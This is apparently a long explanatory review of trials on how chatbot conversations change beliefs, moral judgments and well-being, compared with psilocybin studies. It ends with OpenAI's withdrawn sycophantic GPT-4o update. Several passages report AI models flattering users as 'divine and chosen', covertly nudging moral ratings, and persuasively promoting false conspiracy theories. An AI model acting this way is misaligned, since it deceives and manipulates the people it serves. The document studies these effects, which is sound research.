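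By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, whom GPT-4o had advised about hobbies. Participants whose chatbot had their personal details followed its advice slightly more often than those whose chatbot didn't (77.7% compared with 73.6%). People weren't noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher, and more than 60% followed advice that would have serious consequences or be hard to undo. Religious believers were more likely than others to follow the chatbot's advice. These findings are all based on participants' own reports, which nobody checked.

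The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about something that worried them. At the follow-up, the groups no longer differed.

Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so this result doesn't rule out an effect from talking to it. If a friendly conversation on any subject had improved or damaged people's lives, both groups would have changed together and the comparison would have missed it. Scores in both groups returned roughly to where they had started, which makes a large lasting effect unlikely. But a third group that had no conversation in the trial would have better shown how people's scores change over two or three ordinary weeks.

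The same gap makes it hard to interpret the results of participants who got worse, because nobody knows how many would have done so without any conversation. In every condition, about 6–8% moved into the clinical range on a screening test for depression or anxiety, and a similar share had scores that rose by at least two points. Each test has only two questions and a maximum score of six, so a bad fortnight could be enough to cause either change. The rates were similar whether people had discussed a problem or a hobby, so there is no sign that discussing problems was more harmful.

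The participants also used a safer product than the public did. A second model checked GPT-4o's replies and replaced any that looked harmful before participants saw them. Without this check, 22 of the 2,302 people would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Luettgau and colleagues also acknowledge that single conversations in a general sample are weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot every night for months.

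### Why people who followed the advice felt better

In both groups, people who said they had followed the advice had improved more by the follow-up than people who hadn't. This doesn't show that the advice helped, because participants were randomly assigned only a topic of conversation and chose for themselves whether to follow the advice. Someone who is ready to make changes is more likely to act on a suggestion, and also more likely to feel better three weeks later, whatever the suggestion was. Someone whose mood happens to lift has more energy to act on the advice. A participant who wants to please the researchers may report both following the advice and feeling better.

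The control group makes such explanations more plausible. Its members received advice about things like gardening or board games, yet the link between following advice and feeling better was at least as strong for them. Taking up a hobby might do people good, but it wouldn't fix their careers or marriages. If advice about a serious problem were especially helpful, the difference between those who followed it and those who ignored it should have been larger than in the control group.

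Comparing the two groups doesn't show whether following the advice helped. Among people who had discussed a problem, those who followed the advice did better by 0.11 on the researchers' scale. But only about 16 more people per hundred followed advice in the treatment group than in the control group. Even if the advice caused the entire 0.11 difference, the groups' averages would differ by less than 0.02, which is too small for the trial to have detected.

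Ruth's case has the same structure. Perhaps the chatbot suggested drinking less, she did, and she now feels better. But she may have started asking about guilt because she was already tired of her evenings, and a friend, a book or a bad hangover might then have had the same effect.

### A chatbot that argued about right and wrong

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's moral judgments. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23, and asked them to rate eight short scenarios from 1 (not at all immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. In another, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work.

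After rating four of the scenarios, participants discussed each one for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. After rating the other four, they chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated every scenario again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Ratings that started above 5 fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. Those that started below 5 rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, but only 26 of the people who returned had given any ratings that low. Ratings of scenarios that participants hadn't discussed barely changed.

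The chatbot always pushed people's ratings towards the middle, which is a problem because the ratings were likely to drift that way anyway. Suppose a student usually thinks the teacher with the ruler deserves about a 6, but might say anything from 4 to 8 depending on her mood and how she pictures the scene. If she says 8 today, she will probably give a lower number next time, and if she says 4, a higher one, even if nobody has talked to her about it. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the usual level.

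The undiscussed scenarios don't rule this out, even though their average rating hardly changed. That average would stay about the same if the high ratings fell and the low ones rose.

Teng and colleagues recognised this difficulty and split the undiscussed scenarios into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below. Within the session, ratings changed reliably for the scenarios the chatbot had argued about, but not for either undiscussed group. This is fairly good evidence that the chatbot caused the immediate change.

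The evidence that the change lasted is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, which Teng and colleagues count as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the high ratings of undiscussed scenarios also fell, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean, so the gap between the two sets was closing. They would need to show that, after two weeks, the discussed scenarios had still fallen further from their first ratings than comparable undiscussed ones. Their main two-week comparison can't show this because it again mixes high ratings with low ones.

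The researchers could have avoided the problem by randomly assigning the chatbot to argue for a higher or lower rating. Regression to the mean lowers high ratings whichever side the chatbot takes, so any difference between the two groups would have to come from the arguments.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for one side and like it anyway. The effect was also narrower than the paper's title suggests, since the chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers. The changes it did produce, such as thinking slightly less badly of a teacher with a ruler, are much smaller than losing a religion.

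### Conspiracy theories, argued down and argued up

Researchers have a longer record of changing beliefs about facts. In the best-known example, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Some then discussed it for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to talk them out of it, while others discussed something unrelated. Among those who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and in the experiment with follow-ups, it was still lower two months later. Until then, many psychologists had thought such beliefs met emotional needs and would hardly respond to evidence.

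In June 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper, a formal warning to readers, after the researchers reported errors in their own data. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern*, the researchers had applied their rules for including participants inconsistently, and a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data that September, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. The average fall in belief was still about 20% and lasted two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who wasn't involved in the original work, said he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments.

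The same team later reran the experiment with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) report in *Just the Facts* that belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale after a debunking conversation and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated subject. Participants had to rate their belief at 50 or more, so regression to the mean should have lowered their second ratings a little even without any argument. The control group met the same condition, so its small drop means that regression can explain very little of the effect.

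Most participants became less sure without changing sides. Average belief fell from about 80 to 66, so the typical participant still thought the theory more likely true than false. Among those who had started above 50, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Participants who called the theory very important to their understanding of the world came closest to having a worldview at stake. Relative to the control group, their belief fell by about 10 points and everyone else's by about 15, though that difference could be due to chance.

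*Just the Facts* also tested what made the conversations work by removing one element at a time. The effect changed little when people were told beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds, or when the exchange was presented as a debate. A single tailored message kept about four fifths of the effect. But when the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. Conspiracy believers seem to respond to relevant facts, at least in these experiments.

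Other experiments are consistent with this. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the chatbot still worked on people who thought they were talking to a human, so knowing it is an AI doesn't seem to be essential. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate Dutch and German team, concluded that chatbots persuade people despite seeming like AI, not because of it. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans. The people with the strongest beliefs changed most, which the researchers call promising. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, so the result is encouraging only if those people changed more than equally convinced people in the control group.

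Even if facts drive the effect, chatbots can also persuade people of conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for it or against it. The Hong Kong study needed this design. With a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects, as did later models from Anthropic, Google and xAI.

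People who heard the chatbot argue for the theory rated its arguments as stronger, and the chatbot as more informative and less adversarial, than people who heard it argue against the theory did. About 91% of the theories were false. Ruth may remember her conversations as unusually clear and well argued, but participants in this experiment gave that sort of praise more readily to the chatbot that was misleading them.

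Some results favored the truth. Arguments against a theory were more likely to change someone's mind completely, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it raised belief by 4.6 points, about a third as much as before, but remained almost as good at lowering it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly wouldn't argue for the theories even when told to, and belief fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear it do so. But a chatbot that makes only true statements can still mislead people by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context.

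Nobody knows how long the new conspiracy beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers, for ethical reasons, immediately told participants that the chatbot had misled them and had it correct its false claims. Belief then fell below its starting level. Outside a laboratory, people seldom get such a correction unless they look for one, as Allan Brooks did when he showed his mathematics to a second chatbot.

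It is also unclear what would count as a correction in Ruth's case. These experiments worked because people cited evidence that a chatbot could check, such as how steel behaves in a fire or who was where on a certain day. Ruth could learn that a quotation was fake or that a meditation study had failed to replicate, and still believe that all living things share a consciousness.

### Weeks and months of use

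A worldview usually takes longer than eight minutes to change, so trials of repeated use should be more relevant. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers randomly assigned people to a text or voice chatbot and to different kinds of conversation. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

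Heavier use was associated with more loneliness and more dependence, but the participants largely chose how long to talk. Heavier use was therefore not randomly assigned, just as following GPT-4o's advice was not. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer, long conversations may make people lonelier, or both may be true.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks with people who played word games instead. The researchers found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. However, the chatbot users reported a stronger wish to connect with other people after one week and after two. That could mean the conversations had made company more appealing to them, or had left them without enough of it.

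The longest of these trials tested Mindsurf, a mental health app whose chatbot uses techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that improve their mood. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress. Half got free access to the app, and the other half had to wait six months for it.

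Over those six months, the mental health of women with access improved by 0.29 standard deviations compared with the waiting group. That would put the average woman with access at about the 61st percentile of the waiting group. Women with access also slept better, missed less work and were 35% more likely to have seen a psychotherapist in the previous month. Some would have felt better later anyway, because the researchers had chosen women who were distressed at the start. Comparing them with a similar control group accounts for this, as in the conspiracy experiments.

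In the first week 82% of the women used the app, but fewer than 10% were still active at six months. The benefits persisted anyway. Three months of extra access increased use but brought no further improvement. Angelucci and colleagues think the women had learned habits, such as breathing exercises and sleep routines, that they kept up without the app. So a chatbot's influence can outlast the conversations. If Ruth stopped talking to hers and kept her new belief, that wouldn't show that the chatbot had little to do with it.

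These results look much better than the British ones, but the trials tested different things. The Mexican women were distressed, and the app gave them exercises designed to help. Their control group waited for the app, while the British control group had a pleasant conversation about hobbies. Women who got the app they wanted may have given higher ratings partly because they expected to feel better, and disappointment may have lowered the ratings of those who had to wait. A six-week trial of another app with 486 American students had the same weakness. Its summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health*, reports gains in mood, resilience and sense of belonging compared with students on a waiting list.

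Mindsurf is also a poor comparison for Ruth's case. Its makers restrict the chatbot to mental health, and professionals review some of the conversations. Ruth probably couldn't have used it to discuss whether God keeps a record of sins.

One recent trial combined persuasion with a longer follow-up. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) had Americans talk about the environment with a text chatbot or an animated character, such as a beluga whale or a likeness of Greta Thunberg. About two months later, people who had talked to the whale chose more sustainable products in a simulated shop than people who had talked to nobody. But only 287 of the 576 participants came back, and the study included another session in between. If people who disliked the whale were less likely to return, the result would overstate how persuasive it was. Choosing a refill pouch in a simulated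 shop is also weak evidence that someone's values have changed.

### What none of these trials measured

Between them, the trials cover a good deal of what people would want to know about Ruth, but they cover it in pieces.

| Trial | Last follow-up | Beliefs or values | Effects on people's lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2–3 weeks | None | Well-being, including sleep and anxiety |
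| Teng and colleagues | 2 weeks | Moral ratings of eight scenarios | None |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | 2 months | Belief in conspiracy theories | Intentions only |
| Angelucci and colleagues | 6 months | Sense of control over one's life | Mental health, sleep, work and loneliness |

None of these trials measured all three of lasting worldview change, its effects on people's lives, and the views of their relatives. The trials that changed beliefs didn't measure whether participants' lives went better or worse afterward, while those that tracked people's lives barely measured their beliefs. The measure closest to a worldview was sense of control, or how far people think their own actions determine what happens to them, but someone could gain a greater sense of control without changing their mind about God or morality.

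The researchers in the Mexican trial also relied on each woman's own word for how she treated the people around her, though they had app logs to show how much she used Mindsurf. The women reported how many days in the past week they had raised their voice in anger or helped somebody with homework. Their children could have answered both questions. Travis Tanner made the same sort of claim when he said he was less angry and more patient with his children, and Kay was in a position to check it.

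A participant's rating of her own life is harder to interpret if her values have changed, because she may now be using a different standard. This would matter a great deal in a trial of conversations like Ruth's, where a new standard might be the main result, but it matters less for an app that teaches breathing exercises.

Such a trial would be difficult to run. Researchers can't ethically give people a chatbot designed to talk them out of their religion and wait a year to see what happens to their marriages. The trial would also need to be very large, because few participants would change their worldview. If one user in two hundred did, a trial with 2,000 people in each group would produce about ten such people among the chatbot users, too few to learn much about what happened to their families.

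A more practical trial could recruit people who already plan to discuss religious or moral questions with a chatbot. Researchers would randomly assign each person a model that agrees readily or one that raises objections, then follow both groups for a year. They could compare everyone's sleep, drinking and friendships, not just the converts', without judging whose new beliefs were true. Each participant would also need to name a friend or relative for the researchers to question before the first conversation, since relatives who come forward afterwards are likely to be the upset ones.

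## Psilocybin trials that also asked friends and family

For about twenty years, researchers who study psilocybin, the psychedelic compound in magic mushrooms, have been questioning volunteers' friends and relatives. A single dose can leave someone with new beliefs about God or consciousness. Some of the trials followed people for more than a year. They can't predict how a chatbot will affect someone, because a supervised afternoon with a drug is very different from eight months of typing to a chatbot. But they do show what a friend or relative can add to a person's own account of how their life changed.

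### What volunteers and their friends reported

In 2006 Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a trial with people who had never taken a hallucinogen. In the main part of the trial, 30 volunteers had two sessions, two months apart, one with a high dose of psilocybin and one with methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin, in random order. People can feel methylphenidate working, so it is harder to recognise as the comparison drug than a dummy pill would be.

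Two months after taking psilocybin, about two thirds of the volunteers ranked the session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. At that point, 79% said it had raised their well-being or life satisfaction at least moderately, compared with 21% after methylphenidate. At the 14-month follow-up, 58% still ranked the psilocybin session in their top five and 64% still reported the gain in well-being.

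Each volunteer had also named three friends, relatives or colleagues who expected to keep seeing them. The researchers telephoned these observers before the first session and some weeks after each session, and asked them to rate qualities such as the volunteer's patience, optimism and anger. The ratings improved only slightly after psilocybin. Someone can feel transformed but seem only a little nicer to the people around them, because other people can't necessarily see a sense that life has meaning. The volunteers may also have overestimated how much they had changed.

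*Psilocybin occasioned mystical-type experiences* (2011) describes a later trial in which Griffiths's team gave 18 volunteers several doses. At the two highest doses, 39% had periods of extreme anxiety or fear and 72% had a mystical-type experience. Fourteen months later, the volunteers rated the experience as highly as before, and their observers reported changes consistent with those ratings. In a trial with cancer patients, Griffiths and his colleagues also found that observers' ratings corresponded to the patients' own.

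These observers weren't neutral. The volunteers had picked them, and few people would pick a sister who was likely to disapprove. A friend who had heard about the most meaningful day of someone's life might also have looked for signs of its effects. The researchers asked what the volunteer was like, not how the friend had fared, so Anne could honestly give Ruth higher marks for patience and have nowhere on the form to mention the Sunday lunches.

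### Who volunteered and what they expected

The volunteers in the first trial were unusual too. Schmid and Liechti (2018) point out in *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* that all of them took part in religious or spiritual activities at least occasionally, and 56% did so daily. They weren't paid. Staff spent about eight hours preparing them and told them that psilocybin could increase their awareness and insight.

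People who take psilocybin outside a trial seem to find it less meaningful. *Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health* surveyed such people two to four weeks afterwards, and about 30% ranked the experience among the ten most meaningful of their lives. After two to three months the figure was about 33%, but the number of respondents had fallen from roughly 1,180 to about 660, and those who found the experience most meaningful may have been the most likely to keep responding. The survey respondents' doses and surroundings also differed from those in the trial, so the choice of trial volunteers can't explain the whole gap.

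Blinding, which means keeping volunteers from knowing which drug they have taken, is very hard with psilocybin. A volunteer who expects insight and then sees the walls seem to breathe will probably guess correctly, and may then notice every later sign of insight. The observers can find out by asking. Griffiths's team later compared high doses with a very low one and took care to limit what volunteers and staff expected. After six months, the high-dose groups had still improved more, in their observers' ratings as well as their own. This is stronger evidence, though most people could probably tell a high dose from a very low one.

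### Did their beliefs about reality change?

Ruth's new belief appears almost word for word in a questionnaire for people who take psychedelics, which includes the statement that "mind, consciousness, or soul is a fundamental quality of all things". In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) surveyed 866 people who planned to attend a psychedelic ceremony, though their main before-and-after comparison covers only 122 of them. On average, these 122 had moved away from physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical, and the shift was still present six months later. It was moderate, at 0.46 standard deviations, and larger among people who had never taken a psychedelic before.

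People whose beliefs changed more also tended to report bigger gains in well-being. That doesn't show that the new beliefs made them happier, because a powerful experience could have caused both changes, or feeling better could have made it easier to believe in a conscious universe.

Other people at the ceremony, as well as the drug, may have influenced participants' beliefs. Beliefs shifted more in those who had felt emotionally in step with the group, and this link depended on how readily they usually went along with their peers. Timmermann and colleagues didn't record what the others at the ceremony believed, so they couldn't tell whether participants were adopting the views of those around them.

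In a randomised trial, 59 people with depression received either psilocybin or escitalopram, a common antidepressant. Beliefs shifted away from physicalism only in the psilocybin group. But the difference between the groups was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the expected direction. The more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

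*On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* (2024) reports that a later study by Nayak and colleagues, which followed people over time, found little or no change in such beliefs. So it isn't settled that psychedelics usually change people's picture of reality. The average change could be near zero even if a few people's beliefs changed completely, or if people's beliefs moved in opposite directions. Anyone interested in a case like Ruth's would want to see those people's results separately.

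### Bad experiences that people valued

Losing an old view of reality can be frightening. *Navigating groundlessness* (2025) is an interview study of people who experienced "ontological shock" (no longer knowing what to believe about the nature of the world) after taking psychedelics. It also cites a survey in which half of those who were atheists before taking the psychedelic DMT said they no longer were. The survey was retrospective, so it had no record of what they believed beforehand.

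Smith and Sisti (2020), in *Ethics and ego dissolution*, discuss a survey by Theresa Carbonaro and colleagues of 1,993 people who described their worst experience with psilocybin, mostly outside any clinic. For 39% it was one of the five most challenging experiences of their lives, and three people's accounts were consistent with a lasting psychosis. Even so, 84% said they had benefited from it. Among those whose experience was more than a year earlier, 7.6% had sought treatment for lasting psychological symptoms.

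The figures don't show that people with lasting symptoms usually think the experience was worth it. More people reported no benefit (16%) than sought treatment, so hardly anyone with lasting symptoms may have felt they gained from it. To find out, the researchers would need to report the answers of people with lasting symptoms separately.

A person who suffers for months also has a motive to find some good in it. Their endorsement may still be right, since people do learn from terrible experiences, but a relative who watched those months might weigh the gains and losses differently.

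### Warning people that their values may change

Smith and Sisti argue that psilocybin needs a longer conversation than an antidepressant, whose main risks a doctor can usually explain in a few minutes, because a reasonable patient would want to know that psilocybin might change their values. An atheist may know that other people meet God on psilocybin but assume that they would never believe such a meeting was real. A religious patient may be upset to find that a capsule can produce what they had thought was a divine gift. Patients also can't try a little psilocybin therapy first, as they can with weekly counselling, because a single dose may be enough to change them.

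Smith and Sisti suggest that a clinician could tell patients they may become more spiritual, whether or not they think of themselves as spiritual now, and that their family may see them as different. The clinician would then ask, "Would any of these changes be difficult for you?"

Smith and Sisti argue that psilocybin needs a special warning even though antidepressants and psychotherapy can also change people's personalities. They say its effects on personality seem larger, and that it can give people convictions about God or the unity of all things, which standard personality tests hardly measure. The claim about larger effects now looks weaker. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026) found no difference in personality between healthy volunteers who took psilocybin and those who took a placebo. The trial was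 small and excluded anyone with a psychiatric history, so patients might still respond differently.

Another objection is that the warning could spoil the treatment, which may work partly by making people more open to suggestion. Smith and Sisti answer that patients would want to know this. If the benefits shrink when people are warned, researchers will learn something about how the drug works.

It is also doubtful whether anyone can consent to an experience they can't imagine, a problem L. A. Paul illustrates with the choice to become a vampire. Smith and Sisti point out that people validly agree to marry, move house or start a job without knowing what it will be like. Neitzke-Spruill and colleagues, in *A Transformative Trip?*, interviewed 26 people who had been on psychedelic retreats. Half said their values had changed and ten said their beliefs had, yet 21 felt they'd had enough information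 to decide whether to go. But they said this afterwards, and people who are pleased with a decision may remember it as well informed.

Smith and Sisti present their case as a precaution. They recall that ethicists once worried that face transplants would disturb people's sense of who they were, and that many now think those fears had little basis.

A short equivalent for a chatbot might read: "This program tends to agree with the people who use it. If you talk to it about religion, morality or the meaning of your life for weeks, your beliefs may change. People close to you may notice before you do, and they may not like it. Would that be hard for you?" The warning shouldn't give odds, because nobody knows how often this happens.

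Someone who has just installed the app to get a recipe would ignore this question. Asking it after a user has returned to such subjects on several evenings would be more useful, although the change may have begun by then. Ruth, unlike a psilocybin patient, could stop at any time, so the app could repeat the question every month or two. But each time, the conversations would have influenced her a little more, so her first answer would be the best evidence of what she was originally willing to risk.

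The warning could also backfire, because someone who longs for an awakening might read it as a promise. A company could test for this by showing the warning to a random half of the users who reach that point and comparing them with the other half.

### Measuring a life with a changed ruler

Suppose that before Ruth first asked the chatbot about guilt, she had rated how meaningful her life was and given it 4 out of 10. She now gives it 7, a gain of 3. A researcher then asks her to rate the earlier period again from memory, and she gives it 2, which makes the gain 5.

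The larger figure might be better. Somebody who has never slept well may rate their sleep at 4, have a week of good nights, and realise that it had been a 2 all along. If Ruth has likewise discovered how meaningful a life can be, her old 4 and her new 7 are on different scales, and only the 2 and the 7 can be compared. Researchers call this a response shift, a change in the standards or values by which a person rates their own life.

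But she may remember her old life as worse than it was. Ruth has left her church and hurt her sister, and that is easier to live with if her old life was bleak. In that case, the 4 is the more accurate record and she has gained 3 points. The same doubt applies to the Unification Church members who remembered being miserable before they converted.

Both could be true. If her standards have risen enough to turn an old 4 into a new 3, and a memory error has lowered her retrospective rating by another point, then she has gained 4 points by her present standards, which neither method would show. There may not even be a correct figure. If "meaningful" used to mean being useful to her congregation and now means feeling part of a larger whole, the two ratings measure different things and can't meaningfully be subtracted.

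Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues analysed a trial in which 89 healthy volunteers took one of two doses of psilocybin or a placebo. Twelve weeks after the session, the volunteers rated how much their values had changed since then, on a scale from −2 to +2. Those who had taken psilocybin rated the change in their concern for others at +0.53 or +0.66, depending on the dose, compared with +0.15 in the placebo group. But the volunteers had also filled in questionnaires on empathy and social responsibility before and after the session, and on those the groups didn't differ significantly.

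People who knew they had taken psilocybin may have reported the changes they expected, as Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues acknowledge. The empathy questionnaire may have missed a real change, either because its questions covered the wrong things or because the trial was too small. Response shift could also produce this pattern, because someone who becomes kinder but starts to expect more kindness of themselves might give the same answers as before.

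Griffiths's first trial had a similar result. At 14 months the volunteers said the session had brought lasting benefits, but their scores on questionnaires about personality, mood and quality of life were about the same as when they joined.

Researchers can partly check for response shift by asking people to rate an invented life as well as their own. For example, Ruth might read about a woman who sings in a choir, likes her job and sometimes wonders what it is all for. If Ruth rates this woman's life at 5 before the change and 3 after it, her standards have probably become stricter by about two points, which would explain why she lowered the rating of her own past from 4 to 2. If she gives the woman 5 both times, it is more likely that she now remembers her past as worse than she did before. The check works only if she judges the woman by the standards she applies to herself. It also can't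 show which standards are right, which is the same difficulty as deciding how much weight to give her earlier and later selves.

### How far friends agree with self-ratings

Another person's rating avoids some of these problems, since Anne's standards may not have changed when Ruth's did. But people who know someone well agree only moderately with that person's rating of their own life. In a 2009 review of many studies, Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack found an average correlation of 0.42 between people's ratings of their own well-being and ratings by people who knew them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell exactly together, and 0 that they were unrelated.

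If the ratings follow a bell curve, this means that when someone rates their life as better than average, a person who knows them will do the same about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement about how much someone has changed is probably lower, because each judge has to make two ratings and can be wrong in both.

Some of the disagreement arises because each judge can see different things. In a 2010 study, the psychologist Simine Vazire found that people were better than their friends at judging their own anxiety, while their friends were better at judging how intelligent or creative they were. Ruth should therefore know more than Anne about whether she feels calm, but Anne may know more about whether Ruth has become better company, since Ruth would like to believe she has.

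Averaging the two ratings would work well if Ruth and Anne were estimating the same quantity and their errors were random, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, but they may not be estimating the same quantity. If Ruth rates the change at +3 and Anne rates it at −3, the average is 0, which would hide a painful rift between the two sisters by giving Ruth's case the same score as that of a user whose life hardly changed.

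Averages can hide disagreement between volunteers and their friends. Suppose 100 volunteers each name one friend, and 70 friends report an improvement of one point while 30 report a decline of one point. The average is an improvement of 0.4 points, so the researchers could truthfully say that friends' ratings had improved. If all 100 volunteers said they felt better, the two sets of ratings would look consistent, even though 30 friends thought the volunteer had got worse. When trials report that observers' ratings agreed with volunteers' own, readers need to know how often each volunteer's observers agreed with that volunteer.

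### A study of chatbot users

The suggested year-long trial is for people who plan to discuss religion or morality with a chatbot. Some would talk to a model that agrees readily, and others to one that raises objections. The trial could borrow much from the psilocybin researchers and fix some of the weaknesses in their methods.

Such a study would have to begin before the first of these conversations. Each participant would describe their beliefs, rate their own life and two or three invented lives, and list what they would consider good or bad results. Ruth might have listed drinking less, still being in her church, and still having lunch with Anne as good results. A year later, the researchers would score the result against that list and then ask her to write a new one. If she did well on both lists, her earlier and later judgments would largely agree. If she did well only on the second,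 the study would have found a disagreement that she would not reveal by rating only her present satisfaction.

Every participant would name at least two informants, including, where possible, one who shares their present worldview and one who doesn't. The researchers would interview each informant separately and ask what they had noticed, how it had affected their own life, and whether they were worried. Because these questions are separate, Anne could say that Ruth seemed calmer and also that she missed Ruth, without combining the two into a single score. Informants wouldn't know which model the participant was using unless the participant told them.

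Behavioural records would help where memories differ. With permission, researchers could collect sleep data from a watch, spending on alcohol, or a count of calls between the sisters. Researchers would still have to interpret these records, since fewer calls could mean a quarrel or a busy month. Participants might also agree to share their chat logs, but the study shouldn't depend on this, because the people with the most private conversations would be the most likely to refuse.

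Comparing the two models would show the effect of agreement, but both groups would be talking to a chatbot. A third group could explore the same questions with a reading list and a notebook. People interested in changing their lives often do, and this group would show how many change without a chatbot. Some would use one anyway, so the researchers should ask about it and still count everyone in their randomly assigned group.

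Follow-up should last at least a year, preferably two, with interviews about every three months. Ruth's calm could fade in that time, or she and Anne could make up. Researchers should try hardest to reach participants who stop replying, and could ask informants about them if the participants agreed at the start. Otherwise the study could lose the people who had cut themselves off from everyone.

Such a study would need to be fairly large. If one participant in twenty had a lasting change of worldview, a sample of 1,000 would include about 50 such people. The researchers could then estimate how often users and their informants disagreed about the change to within about 14 percentage points. That would be enough to tell whether a case like Ruth and Anne's is typical or rare, but not to compare Baptists with atheists or one model with another.

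A single score for each person would lose most of this information. The researchers could instead report how often the participant and informant both saw an improvement, both saw a decline, or disagreed, and then describe the disagreements in detail. They should also say what each person was judging. If Ruth reported peace of mind and Anne reported an empty chair, the results could include both answers unchanged.

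## What the developer decides: GPT-4o and systems that shape preferences

A developer has to decide how agreeable a model will be before releasing it, so OpenAI couldn't wait for a two-year study to decide how ChatGPT should reply to people like Ruth. That decision affects what many people come to believe. OpenAI has had to make it several times for GPT-4o, the model Micky Small talked to. It withdrew one version because it flattered people, and later brought GPT-4o back because people missed it.

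### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update on 25 April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, and withdrew it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had wanted to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive, but the result was "overly flattering or agreeable". It also called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous", in a line quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The company admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are a risky guide because Claude users tended to rate conversations highly when they had just adopted a false belief.

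OpenAI published a longer explanation that May. In the part Willison quoted, OpenAI concluded that problems with a model's personality should be enough to stop a launch. It also acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which hadn't been a primary focus. So OpenAI had been influencing how people thought about their marriages and faith without having considered it much.

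An anonymous user complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the model had been telling people they were "divine and chosen". ChatGPT called Travis Tanner a spark bearer around the same time. Nobody has shown that the GPT-4o update caused his awakening, but if it did, OpenAI withdrew it too late for him, because he was still talking to Lumina in July. OpenAI announced the withdrawal, but many users don't read a company's news page. A notice inside the conversations from those few days would have given people like Travis a reason to reread the praise more sceptically.

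### The model that users wanted back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers protested, and Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

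OpenAI said that by January newer models had improved enough to replace GPT-4o. Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026) adds that the company wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which would be 100,000 people if 100 million used ChatGPT that day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. It also doesn't measure how much those people would lose.

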